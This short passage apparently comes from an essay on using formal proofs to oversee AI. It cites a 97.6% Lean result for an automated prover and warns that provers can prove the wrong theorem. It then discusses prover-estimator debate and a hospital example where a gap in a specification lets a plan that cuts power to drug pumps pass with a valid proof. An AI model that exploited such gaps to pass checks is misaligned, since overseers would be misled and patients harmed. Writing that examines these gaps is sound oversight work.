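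Most questions don't come with a formal statement that experts have already examined. Igor Rivin (*From 67% to 97%*, 2026) tested Harmonic's automated prover, Aristotle, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Lean accepted its proofs for 97.6% of them, but Rivin warns that a prover can prove the wrong theorem. For example, a statement about every number that is both greater than 1 and less than 0 is easy to prove because there are no such numbers.

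*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests asking debaters for Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and using the estimator for less precise ones. Someone still has to decide which formal claim represents the real question. The hospital could ask for a proof that a plan never cuts power to any device on a list of essential equipment. If the list leaves out the drug pumps, a plan that switches them off can pass with a valid proof.
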